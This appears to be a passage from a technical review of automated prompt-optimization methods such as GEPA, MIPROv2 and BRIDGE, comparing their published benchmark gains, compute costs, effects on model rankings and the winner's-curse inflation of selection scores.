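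Tang and colleagues also report that DAWN-ICL beats human-labelled demonstrations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 48.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, against 45.4% for human-labelled demonstrations. But DAWN-ICL also corrects for the model's tendency to favour certain answers whatever the question. Without that correction, it scored slightly lower than human-labelled demonstrations with both Llama 3.1 8B (45.0%) and Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-4o mini, it led by 2.6 points even without the correction.

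DAWN-ICL searches at run time, since it works on the test questions and leaves no prompt to reuse. HiAR-ICL works partly in advance and partly at run time, since it builds its cards once but then makes several attempts at every question.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

MIPROv2 is built for programs that call a model in several places, each with its own prompt. For each prompt, it generates a pool of instructions and a pool of demonstration sets. It makes the demonstrations by running the program on training questions and saving successful runs. Once all the pools are complete, it searches for the best combination. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and uses it as the main comparison. In the paper's tests, each pool had 18 entries, so a program with one prompt had 18 × 18 = 324 combinations, and one program with four prompts had 324⁴, or about 11 billion.

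MIPROv2 deals with this by Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the best setting of something that is expensive to test. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to pick a promising combination, tests that combination, and updates the model. The version in MIPROv2, called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, divides past trials into a good group and the rest, then looks for options that are more common in the good group. Suppose that after 20 trials, instruction 7 appears in 3 of the 5 best and in 1 of the other 15. Its frequencies are 60% and 6.7%, a ratio of 9, so the program is likely to try it again with different demonstrations. (Real implementations smooth these frequencies, since the counts are so small.)

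This makes good use of each score, because the program can use the result for one combination to learn about every other combination that shares a part with it. But the search can't find anything outside its pools. If all 18 instructions omit a crucial fact about the task, only a demonstration can supply it. The program also doesn't use the errors it finds during the search to propose new instructions.

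BRIDGE, introduced in *From Few to Many* (2025), applies Bayesian optimization to long prompts with many demonstrations. It is based on the observation that a few influential examples often account for much of the benefit of a large set. The method alternates between two steps. First, Bayesian optimization looks for a small set of solved examples that gives a high score. Then the task model uses that set as demonstrations and writes new worked solutions to the other training questions, which produces a large set again. The next round picks the strongest examples from this improved set. Unlike MIPROv2, BRIDGE renews its pool between searches, and the quality of the new solutions depends on the examples it has just chosen.

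### How GEPA rewrites instructions

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) changes only the instructions, and each change responds to particular failures. Besides the selection set, it needs a feedback set of tasks from which the proposer learns. It first scores the starting prompt on the whole selection set, then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an existing candidate to develop.
2. Run it on three tasks from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, any use of tools, the scores, and whatever the scoring program can say in words, such as an error message or a list of requirements the answer failed to meet.
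3. Show all this to the proposer along with the current instruction. The proposer works out what went wrong and writes a new instruction, including any facts about the task that the model will need.
4. Run the new candidate on the same three tasks. Discard it unless its average score improved.
5. If it improved, score it on the full selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

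One of the programs answers questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Its starting instruction for the second search was simply to write a query from the named inputs. GEPA's final version explained that the first search had used the original question, so the second should look for what was still missing, often a broader or related subject. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

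The rule for step 1 gives the method the second half of its name. The program finds the best score that any candidate has achieved on each selection task, and a candidate can become a parent only if it matches that best score on at least one task. The program also drops any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on some. Here is an invented example with four tasks:

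| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% | 3/5 |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% | 2/5 |
| C | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 25% | 0 |

A dominates C, so the program drops C. B has a lower average than A but stays because it is the only candidate that solves task 4. The program chooses between the remaining candidates in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best or tied for best, so it develops B two times in five. A greedy search would always develop A and might miss what B's instruction got right.

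Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2025. GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points. When they changed only the selection rule, always developing the best candidate raised it by 6.1 points and beam search by 5.1, so about half of GEPA's gain came from how it chooses which candidate to develop.

### GEPA's published gains

The main tests used Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, both released in April 2025, and each model was its own proposer. The comparison methods were MIPROv2 and, for Qwen3 8B only, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. The table gives test scores in percent. "Split" is the number of tasks used for feedback, selection and testing.

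| Benchmark | Split | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-article questions) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 150 / 300 / 294 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
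| PUPA (protecting private data) | 111 / 111 / 221 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 45 / 45 / 30 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 each | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Mean | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

On average, GEPA beat MIPROv2 by 7.0 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.5 on GPT-4.1 Mini, and it was ahead on every benchmark. The abstract's "over 10%" refers to the largest differences on single benchmarks. The tables give one score for each method on each benchmark, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the searches were repeated. For AIME, the model answered each of the 30 test problems five times, which reduces the random variation from its answers but not from the choice of problems. With 300 test questions, a score near 60% has a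 standard error of 2.8 points, so many of the single-benchmark leads could be due to chance, though GEPA's lead in all 12 comparisons counts in its favour. Later independent tests, covered in the next section, are a better guide to what a user can expect.

GEPA's average lead over reinforcement learning (GRPO) was 5.9 points, but nearly all of it came from HotpotQA (19 points) and HoVer (14 points). On the other four benchmarks the lead averaged less than one point, and GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the scoring program's feedback to GEPA's proposer listed the documents the search had failed to find, while GRPO received only the score. This extra information probably explains some of GEPA's lead, but it can't explain all of it, because TextGrad received similar feedback on GPT-4.1 Mini and averaged 59.1%, compared with GEPA's 65.2%.

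The reinforcement learning was also on a small scale. It used 24,000 runs per benchmark, whereas Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands. So the comparison shows that GEPA learns more from a few thousand runs, but not which method would do better with hundreds of thousands.

The GEPA paper also says that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where the winning prompt appeared after 678 runs. But nobody can know at that point that no better prompt will turn up, and the full search took 3,593 runs, about a seventh of GRPO's total. Across the six benchmarks, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per search, about the same budget as MIPROv2 on each. A run can include several model calls, because some of these programs have several prompts. GEPA called the proposer only 17 to 92 times per search. All the GEPA searches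 on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total.

GEPA's instructions transferred between models better than DeBoP's demonstrations did. Instructions found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from searching on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This may be because any model that can follow an explanation of a task can benefit from it, while a demonstration may work best for the model that wrote it.

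The same search can also find bad prompts. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems without contradicting the task or omitting anything necessary. The resulting prompt mixed trivia, such as the length of the Nile, with the directions for formatting the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the directions in place of its answer. The low score reflected a misread formatting rule, and the model may have been as good at mathematics as before.

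### More candidates, or more careful scoring?

GEPA uses most of its budget for scoring. With a selection set of 300 tasks, a rewrite that fails the three-task test uses 6 runs, and one that passes uses 306. On HotpotQA, the budget of 6,871 runs was enough to fully score only about 20 rewrites. GEPA could have scored many more by using fewer tasks for each, but the scores would have been less reliable.

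A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a search has 6,000 runs for scoring, and the candidates' true accuracies vary around 80% in a bell curve. The last two columns show how many points better than the average candidate the winner really is, when the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points or 6 points. (The calculation treats the errors in different candidates' scores as independent.)

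| Candidates | Tasks per candidate | Standard error of each score | Real advantage, if candidates vary by 3 points | Real advantage, if they vary by 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 300 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 150 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 60 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 11.4 |

When candidate prompts differ a lot, even a rough score will find a good one, so it is better to try many of them. Testing 100 prompts on 60 tasks each is worse than testing 10 on 600 each if the prompts are similar, because 60 tasks are too few to show which is best. Late in a search, when most candidates are small variations on a good prompt, it is probably better to test fewer of them on more tasks.

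*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, October 2026) separates searching for prompts from validating them. The program first builds a pool of 100 prompts without using the selection set. It picks up to five parent prompts at a time and runs each on 15 training questions. From those answers it forms five groups of three, each with at least one error, and the proposer writes a revision for each group. A revision joins the pool if it beats its parent on the group's three questions, and it can then become a parent itself. Because no revision has to wait for a full score, the program can work on many in parallel. Once the pool is complete, the program chooses 20 prompts to score on the full selection set and returns the best one.

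They chose the 20 in two ways. One picked prompts at random but always included the starting prompt. The other used a small neural network to predict each prompt's score from its text, and also favoured prompts unlike those already scored. These are the average test scores on five benchmarks, in percent. Each is the mean of three rounds of answering with the same final prompt, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

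| Model | Start | MIPROv2 | GEPA (30 full scores) | Random 20 of 100 | Predicted 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.4 | 22.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.4 | 40.9 | 43.0 | 45.2 | 45.7 |

Both versions beat GEPA on average while using a third fewer full scores. The leads were small, at 0.7 to 2.7 points, and each average has a standard error of 1 to 1.5. The neural network added little, since it beat random choice in five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark and lost in the other five.

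The random version is more informative because choosing the best of 20 prompts drawn at random from 100 gives no more choice than having 20 prompts in the first place. If the larger pool helped, its typical prompt must have been better, perhaps because prompts went through more rounds of revision. The trees fit this explanation, since the average prompt was more revisions away from the start than in GEPA's trees in nine of the ten combinations.

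Building the pool took longer than the full scoring in seven of the ten combinations. The total time was still lower than for GEPA with 20 full scores in eight of the ten, but Zhou and Cheng leave a comparison at equal total budgets to future work. Their results support postponing full scores until the pool is ready, but don't show how large the pool should be.

### The methods compared

The compute figures below come from the published tests. Each is for one search, except where the method also works at run time, and is given in runs of the task model unless the entry says otherwise.

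| Method | What varies | Who proposes | How the program chooses | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE (2022) | Instruction | A language model, from solved examples | Keeps the highest scores | 150 prompts scored per task in PromptAgent's comparison |
| OPRO (2023) | Instruction | A language model that sees past scores | Builds on high-scoring instructions | One scoring round per instruction |
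| PromptAgent | Instruction | A stronger model, from errors | Tree search | About 2,000 to 11,000 |
| HiAR-ICL | Sequence of reasoning actions | Task model | Tree search, then matching to each question | 200 trees, then several attempts per new question |
| DAWN-ICL | Order of questions, which become demonstrations | Task model supplies the answers | Tree search guided by confidence | About 5 times the time of a single pass |
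| DeBoP | One demonstration and its step plan | Task model | Tree search | 250 for the plans, then 50 per candidate |
| BRIDGE | Set of demonstrations | Task model writes new solutions | Bayesian optimization | One scoring round per set tried, plus new solutions each round |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and demonstration sets | Task model, before the search | Bayesian optimization over a fixed pool | 2,270 to 6,926 |
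| GEPA | Instructions | Task model, from errors and written feedback | Develops candidates that are best on some task | 1,839 to 7,051, plus 17 to 92 proposer calls |
| Zhou and Cheng | Instruction | Task model, from errors | Screens on 3 tasks, then fully scores 20 of 100 | 6,000 for full scores on 300 tasks, plus building the pool |

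## How much does prompt search raise the scores of current models?

On tasks not used in the search, recent gains range from zero to more than 40 points, and some searches have lowered scores. The largest gains are on office-style agent tasks where the default prompt did badly. On mathematics and science benchmarks that a model already handles well, the gain is usually below 10 points and often zero.

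Researchers have published very little about prompt search on the strongest reasoning models. The one reported gain for OpenAI's gpt-6, for instance, comes from 20 test tasks. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below are held-out scores from a single search.

### Mathematics and question answering

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compared two search methods, GEPA and SkillOpt, on two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. GEPA rewrites a prompt in response to its failures. SkillOpt edits a separate document of advice that accompanies the prompt, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on the selection set. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes in both methods.

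The default prompt was a single line, such as an instruction to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box. The researchers also tried a prompt they had written by hand. The test tasks were 250 competition problems from MATH-500 and 500 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two of the ten paragraphs it receives. MATH-500 scores are percentages of correct answers, and HotpotQA scores measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

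| Model and benchmark | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |

On MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek's score by 5.6 points and Qwen's by 7.6, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance in the choice of problems. Neither search helped on HotpotQA. For Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line prompt and returned it unchanged. SkillOpt accepted one edit for Qwen that raised the selection score from 62.0 to 77.6, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. (The next section explains how selection can produce such reversals.) SkillOpt's accepted edit for DeepSeek told the model to keep qualifying phrases, so it would answer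 "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference was "8,211".

The researchers then checked every MATH-500 problem on which DeepSeek's result changed. GEPA's prompt turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 14 out of 250. Under the default prompt, the model had reached its limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving an answer in 12 of the 18 cases. In the other 6, its answer had been mathematically equivalent to the reference but in the wrong form, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected a mathematical mistake.

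Nobody did the same check for Qwen. The prompt found for it also included an instruction to avoid loops and exhaustive searches, and the token limit was the same, so fewer unfinished answers may explain much of its gain too. If so, a higher token limit could have raised the score without prompt search.

The team had run the whole Qwen experiment once before, but server errors destroyed between 24 and 40 of the 250 answers for each prompt. In that run, GEPA gained 4.8 points on MATH-500 and SkillOpt gained 6.0, which would make SkillOpt the better method. Because of the missing answers, the first run is weak evidence of how much repeated searches vary.

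### Agents that research, schedule and look things up

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better-tested gains. The agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims, and whether the citations are properly numbered. Smaller models judge relevance and support.

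GEPA, with GPT-5.5 as the proposer, rewrote the agent's two main prompts. The average score on 500 test tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). None of the test topics had appeared in the search. Two more searches raised the score by 0.130 and 0.112, so the average gain across the three searches was 0.107.

Most of the improvement was in the citations. On 200 of the test tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 89.5% to 92.5%, while the citation measures for working links, relevance and factual support each rose by about 9 points. The new prompts told the agent to attach one citation to each claim, to check that the page supported the claim, and to cite only pages in the collection.

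Nearly half the words in the winning prompts were questions from the search, with their answers and sources. Yet the gain on the 24 questions that GEPA had learned from was 0.090, hardly more than on new topics. When the researchers removed the copied answers and kept the general rules, the shorter version kept 57% of the gain on 100 tasks (0.047 of 0.083), though with so few tasks even the 0.047 could be chance. They say a practitioner could write this version by hand. That may be true, but the rules came from the search, so the test doesn't show that anyone would have thought of them without it.

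Much larger gains appear in *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026), a study of business tasks by employees of UiPath, which sells software agents. They compared GEPA with their own method, ReAPO, in which an agent reads the failures, rewrites the prompt and tests it again. ReAPO develops one line of prompts, whereas GEPA keeps a pool. GPT-5 was both the task model and the proposer, and attempted the test tasks five times with each final prompt. These are the average scores in percent:

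| Task | Default prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up insurance claims and advising on appeals | 57.3 | 90.3 | 80.2 |
| Scheduling meetings | 44.0 | 70.0 | 85.9 |
| Answering product questions | 83.7 | 73.3 | 92.6 |
| Routing customer enquiries | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

The reported scores for product questions are all multiples of 1/135, which fits a test set of 27 tasks attempted five times. GEPA's 10-point loss is then about three tasks, and ReAPO's 9-point gain is between two and three. The published intervals are narrower than such a small test set would suggest because they cover only the variation between repeated runs. GEPA also had to use the same tasks for feedback and for selection, which may have lowered its score. The gains of 26 to 42 points on meetings are harder to explain by chance.

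### Small and absent gains

*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) found no gain from prompt search on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The task model, qwen3.8-flash, answered 87.3% of 190 held-out questions correctly with the default prompt. The other prompts, some of which came from search, scored between 85.3% and 88.6%. GEPA ran 28 rounds of revision and accepted none of the revisions. On AIME, the model already solved all 60 problems with the default prompt.

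Scores on chess puzzles have much more room to rise. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 559 held-out puzzles. It ran six search methods three times each (one method didn't work with one model), starting from a one-line instruction to find the best move. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which rose from 26.3% to 33.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 27B and a small model called Jev each gained about 2 points. These figures are for each model's best method, chosen by its test score, so they are slightly too high.

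GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.7% of the puzzles by default. No method raised this average, and one that adds demonstrations lowered it to 23.2%. Luna failed about two thirds of the puzzles by default, so the lack of improvement can't be because its score was already near the maximum.

Hand-written prompt variations produced similar results in olympiad mathematics. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested prompts for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on AIMO 3, a 50-problem competition. The system attempted each problem eight times and chose an answer by weighted vote. With the default prompt, it solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With eight other prompts or mixtures of prompts, it solved between 36 and 41 on the first run of each. The 41 came from a prompt that had the model write code first, but the system solved only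 38 and 34 in two repeat runs with that prompt.

Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the average to 31.0 out of 50 problems over three runs. Nitarach therefore contrasts a difference of about 8 problems (about 17 percentage points) between models with one of about 2 problems (about 4 percentage points) between prompts. The comparison is limited because most of the prompts ran only once and no program searched for better ones. It shows that a few sensible alternative prompts didn't beat a good default. The size of the model effect also depends on which two models are compared.

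Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a prompt search for models from 2025 on 112 forecasting questions, then tested the two best prompts for each model on 230 others. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0, and one who matches the Metaculus community's forecasts scores 38.8, the maximum.

| Model | Default prompt | First searched prompt | Second searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
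| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The 90% intervals extend 4 to 8 points either way. The second prompt for GPT-4.1-nano is clearly better than the default, but DeepSeek-R1's apparent losses could be due to chance. The default prompt already included instructions to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome could come about. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three, may have had little to gain from more instructions like these.

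### When are the gains large?

Prompt search did not raise scores on HotpotQA in one study but raised them a lot in another. Giummarra and colleagues supplied the paragraphs that contained the answer, so a one-line instruction was enough to score about 82. Dumitrescu and colleagues used the version from the GEPA paper, where the program writes its own search queries with little guidance from the default instructions. They tested two Qwen3.5 models on this and other benchmarks from that paper, with each model proposing its own prompts. The table gives average scores in percent over five runs with each final prompt.

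| Model | Benchmark | Test tasks | Default prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | HotpotQA | 300 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HoVer | 300 | 36.9 | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LiveBench-Math | about 123 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AIME 2025 | 30 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | HotpotQA | 300 | 60.2 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | HoVer | 300 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
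| Qwen3.5-122B | AIME 2025 | 30 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 82.7 |

This is also an independent check on GEPA. GEPA raised scores by 9 to 20 points where the program had to write queries and by 7 points on LiveBench-Math. It did not raise them on AIME, where 30 problems are too few to tell a small loss from chance. With the default prompts, the larger model did no better than the smaller one on HotpotQA, which suggests that poor instructions were limiting both. A search may not improve a prompt that is already good. In a pilot with a carefully written HotpotQA prompt, Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA returned the prompt unchanged and SkillOpt rejected all 20 proposed edits.

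Format errors can make the default score misleadingly low. Sadjoli and colleagues give examples from models released in 2024. Their scoring program for arithmetic problems took the last number in the response as the answer. One model correctly worked out that Tom had 91 trees left but ended the sentence with "after 10 years", so the program read its answer as 10 and marked it wrong. The prompt found by search told the model to put the final answer at the end. On another task, a model scored zero because it surrounded its structured output with an explanation. On a third, extracting data from delivery notes, one model had been returning empty fields. Prompt search raised its score on 96 test documents from 24.6% to 73.1%.

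Searches can also find conventions that the default prompt doesn't mention. For example, in Yang and Li's gpt-6 result, GEPA raised the score on a financial analysis task from 0.704 to 0.844. Part of the new prompt, derived from feedback on failures, described the required format of the summary and how the scoring program would penalize violations. When the researchers deleted that part, the score fell to 0.809, so about a quarter of the gain came from learning the scoring rules. They attribute the rest to clearer instructions for the task. Both shares are imprecise because the result comes from 20 test tasks and one search.

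A proposer can't learn an unusual convention unless the feedback reveals it. When Lumer and colleagues repeated their experiment with feedback that gave only an overall score, the average change on 120 test tasks was −0.021, compared with +0.075 when the feedback discussed each part of the score (two searches for each kind of feedback). Dumitrescu and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task. With GPT-5 as the proposer and GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, hiding the details of failures made little difference when the task was to write database queries (76.5% against 77.1%). GPT-5 probably already knew enough about database queries to write good instructions. On meeting scheduling, the score was 71.1% with the details and 36.1% without them, well below the default prompt's 51.4%.

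Prompt search can raise a score only if there is room for improvement, and the chess results show that it may fail even then. Yang and Li attribute failures to missing knowledge, too small an output limit, or misunderstandings about the format or task, and argue that prompt search can fix only the last. On a difficult set of exam questions, every method they tried solved only 2 or 3 of 30. When they limited qwen3.8-flash to 150 tokens, every prompt scored near the floor. But their rule about output limits is too strict. DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500 came largely from finishing within 4,096 tokens, so a prompt can help under a tight limit if a shorter answer would fit.

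The type of prompt edit that helps also varies by task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses edits made by several search methods. Edits that made a prompt more complex were associated with lower scores in mathematics and in questions that combine several facts, while step-by-step instructions were associated with higher scores in logical tasks. These are correlations, so the edits may not have caused the differences. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration change that raised scores for classifying users' requests by 4.6 points on one deployment, lowered them by 3.4 on a second and had no effect on a third. A gain measured on one system is therefore weak evidence that another system would gain too.

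### Would repeated attempts do as well?

Instead of running a search, one could use the same computation to try each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these two options for harness evolution, a broader kind of search. A harness is everything around the model that lets it work as an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control program. Harness evolution works like a prompt search, except that the proposer can change any of these parts.

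The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each method was limited to five rounds. In one condition, the agent had no way to check its work, so when it made several attempts it had to choose between them itself. In the other, it could use each task's tests to check whether an attempt had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models and two runs.

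| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution over five rounds | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Repeated attempts did better in both conditions. With tests available, a single attempt with the evolved harness solved 69.7% of the tasks, only 2 points more than the original harness. Most of the rise to 79.0% therefore came from making five attempts.

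The researchers also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Each of these 34 tasks counts for about 3 points, so the result rules out a large general improvement but not a gain of a few points. The result is also only indirect evidence about prompt search, because a harness has many more parts to change and a search limited to prompts might make better use of five rounds.

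Repeated attempts help most when a checker can recognize correct answers. Nitarach reports an analysis by the organizers of the AIMO 3 competition, in which gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts. Voting over eight attempts solved 39.3. A reliable checker could therefore recover several problems, more than any of Nitarach's prompts did. Without a checker, the Terminal-Bench models gained 4 points from five attempts, similar to many of the gains from prompt search.

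Prompt search and repeated attempts also differ in how much compute they need, because a searched prompt can be reused, while repeated attempts must be made again for each question. Suppose a search takes 4,000 runs, which is within the range for GEPA. Making five attempts instead of one takes four extra runs per question, so the two approaches use the same number of extra runs at 1,000 questions. An evaluation with 200 tasks would need fewer runs with repeated attempts, while a company answering a million questions would need far fewer with the search. A searched prompt is usually longer, though, so each run uses more tokens. GEPA's prompt increased the total number of tokens per question by 63% for Qwen on MATH-500, and by about 32% for the deep-research agent.

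Wang and colleagues found a different result in long games. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its harness during play and 43.3 when it could only revise its strategy. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 and 21.1. Both versions had a budget of 2,000 actions. Much of the improvement came from tools the agents wrote, such as a program that compares successive frames. The search happened at run time, with the harness adapted separately to each game, so the scores don't show how a finished prompt would do on new games.

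### Does a search change which model ranks first?

If some models gain more than others, a comparison based on one shared prompt may pick the wrong winner. Sadjoli and colleagues tested this with five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on eight datasets. They searched for a better instruction for each model, using TextGrad with GPT-4o as the proposer, and compared the rankings before and after. The scores on 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K show the kind of change they found:

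| Model | Default prompt | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 |

Model D rose from a tie for third place under the default prompt to first place after the search. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, summarizes such changes by comparing every pair of models. It is 1 if every pair stays in the same order, −1 if every pair switches, and 0 if as many switch as stay. The average over the eight datasets was 0.23, so roughly four pairs in ten switched places.

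Some of this reordering is probably noise. On GSM8K, the default scores lie within 4.3 points of each other, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3 points. A new set of 300 problems could have changed the order even with the same prompts. Two of the other datasets had only 61 and 74 test questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers ran each search once, so nobody knows how much a second search would change the rankings. They also left out reasoning models, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

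Some individual datasets also have problems. The 56 test items for one task included the items used in the search. In the published table, most of the figures for the MMLU benchmark are copies of the GSM8K figures, so readers can't check the MMLU ranking.

Some changes are too large to be noise. Model D's gain of 11.7 points on GSM8K is about four times its standard error. On 500 science questions from OpenbookQA, model A rose from 66.4% to 96.8% and moved from last place to second. But adding some randomly chosen demonstrations to the default prompt was enough to raise its score to 97.4%, so it had ranked last because of a bad prompt, and finding a better one didn't require a search.

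The chess study by Lesort and colleagues is a useful comparison because it includes newer models and repeated searches. If each of the eight models uses its best search method, the published averages give a Kendall's tau of 0.86 between the rankings before and after prompt search. Only two of the 28 pairs of models switch order, because Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtakes GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark. If every model uses GEPA, the ranking doesn't change.

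Rankings were more stable here partly because the default scores ranged from 6% to 32%, so most models were too far apart for a gain of a few points to change their order. Flash Lite now leads Luna by only 2.2 points and Muse Spark by 1.1, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of puzzles. Another set of puzzles might put it third again. There is stronger evidence that Flash Lite roughly caught up with both models after starting more than 5 points behind, even though the same searches were run on them.

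## Why does the winning prompt score better in the search than on new tasks?

A search keeps whichever prompt scored highest on the selection set. Giummarra and colleagues point out that doing this repeatedly on one small set inflates the best score. Part of the winning prompt's lead comes from tasks in the set that happen to suit it, and that part disappears on new tasks. This effect, called the winner's curse, can make a useless or harmful change look like an improvement.

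A prompt's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out tasks. A gain's overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out tasks, which equals the winning prompt's inflation minus the default prompt's. The default prompt's inflation averages zero because nobody chose that prompt for its score, but on a small selection set it can be several points above or below zero.

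### Sixteen equally good prompts

Suppose a search scores 16 prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt would get 60% of all such tasks right. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points, so some prompts will score near 50% and others near 70%. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 16 scores will on average be 1.77 standard errors too high, which is the expected maximum of 16 random draws from a standard normal distribution. That is 12 points, so the winning prompt will average 72% in the search and 60% on new tasks.

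The prompts' errors are not independent, because all the prompts face the same 50 tasks. An unusually easy set raises every score, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. Two prompts' scores can differ only because of tasks that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If their errors were independent, two prompts would disagree in this way on 48% of tasks (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but rewrites of one prompt, answered by the same model, usually disagree less often.

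Suppose any two prompts disagree on 20% of tasks. The difference between their results on a single task has a variance of 0.20, and each prompt contributes half of it. Over 50 tasks, the error specific to each prompt's score is √(0.10 / 50), or 4.5 points. The winner's score is now 1.77 × 4.5, or about 8 points, too high.

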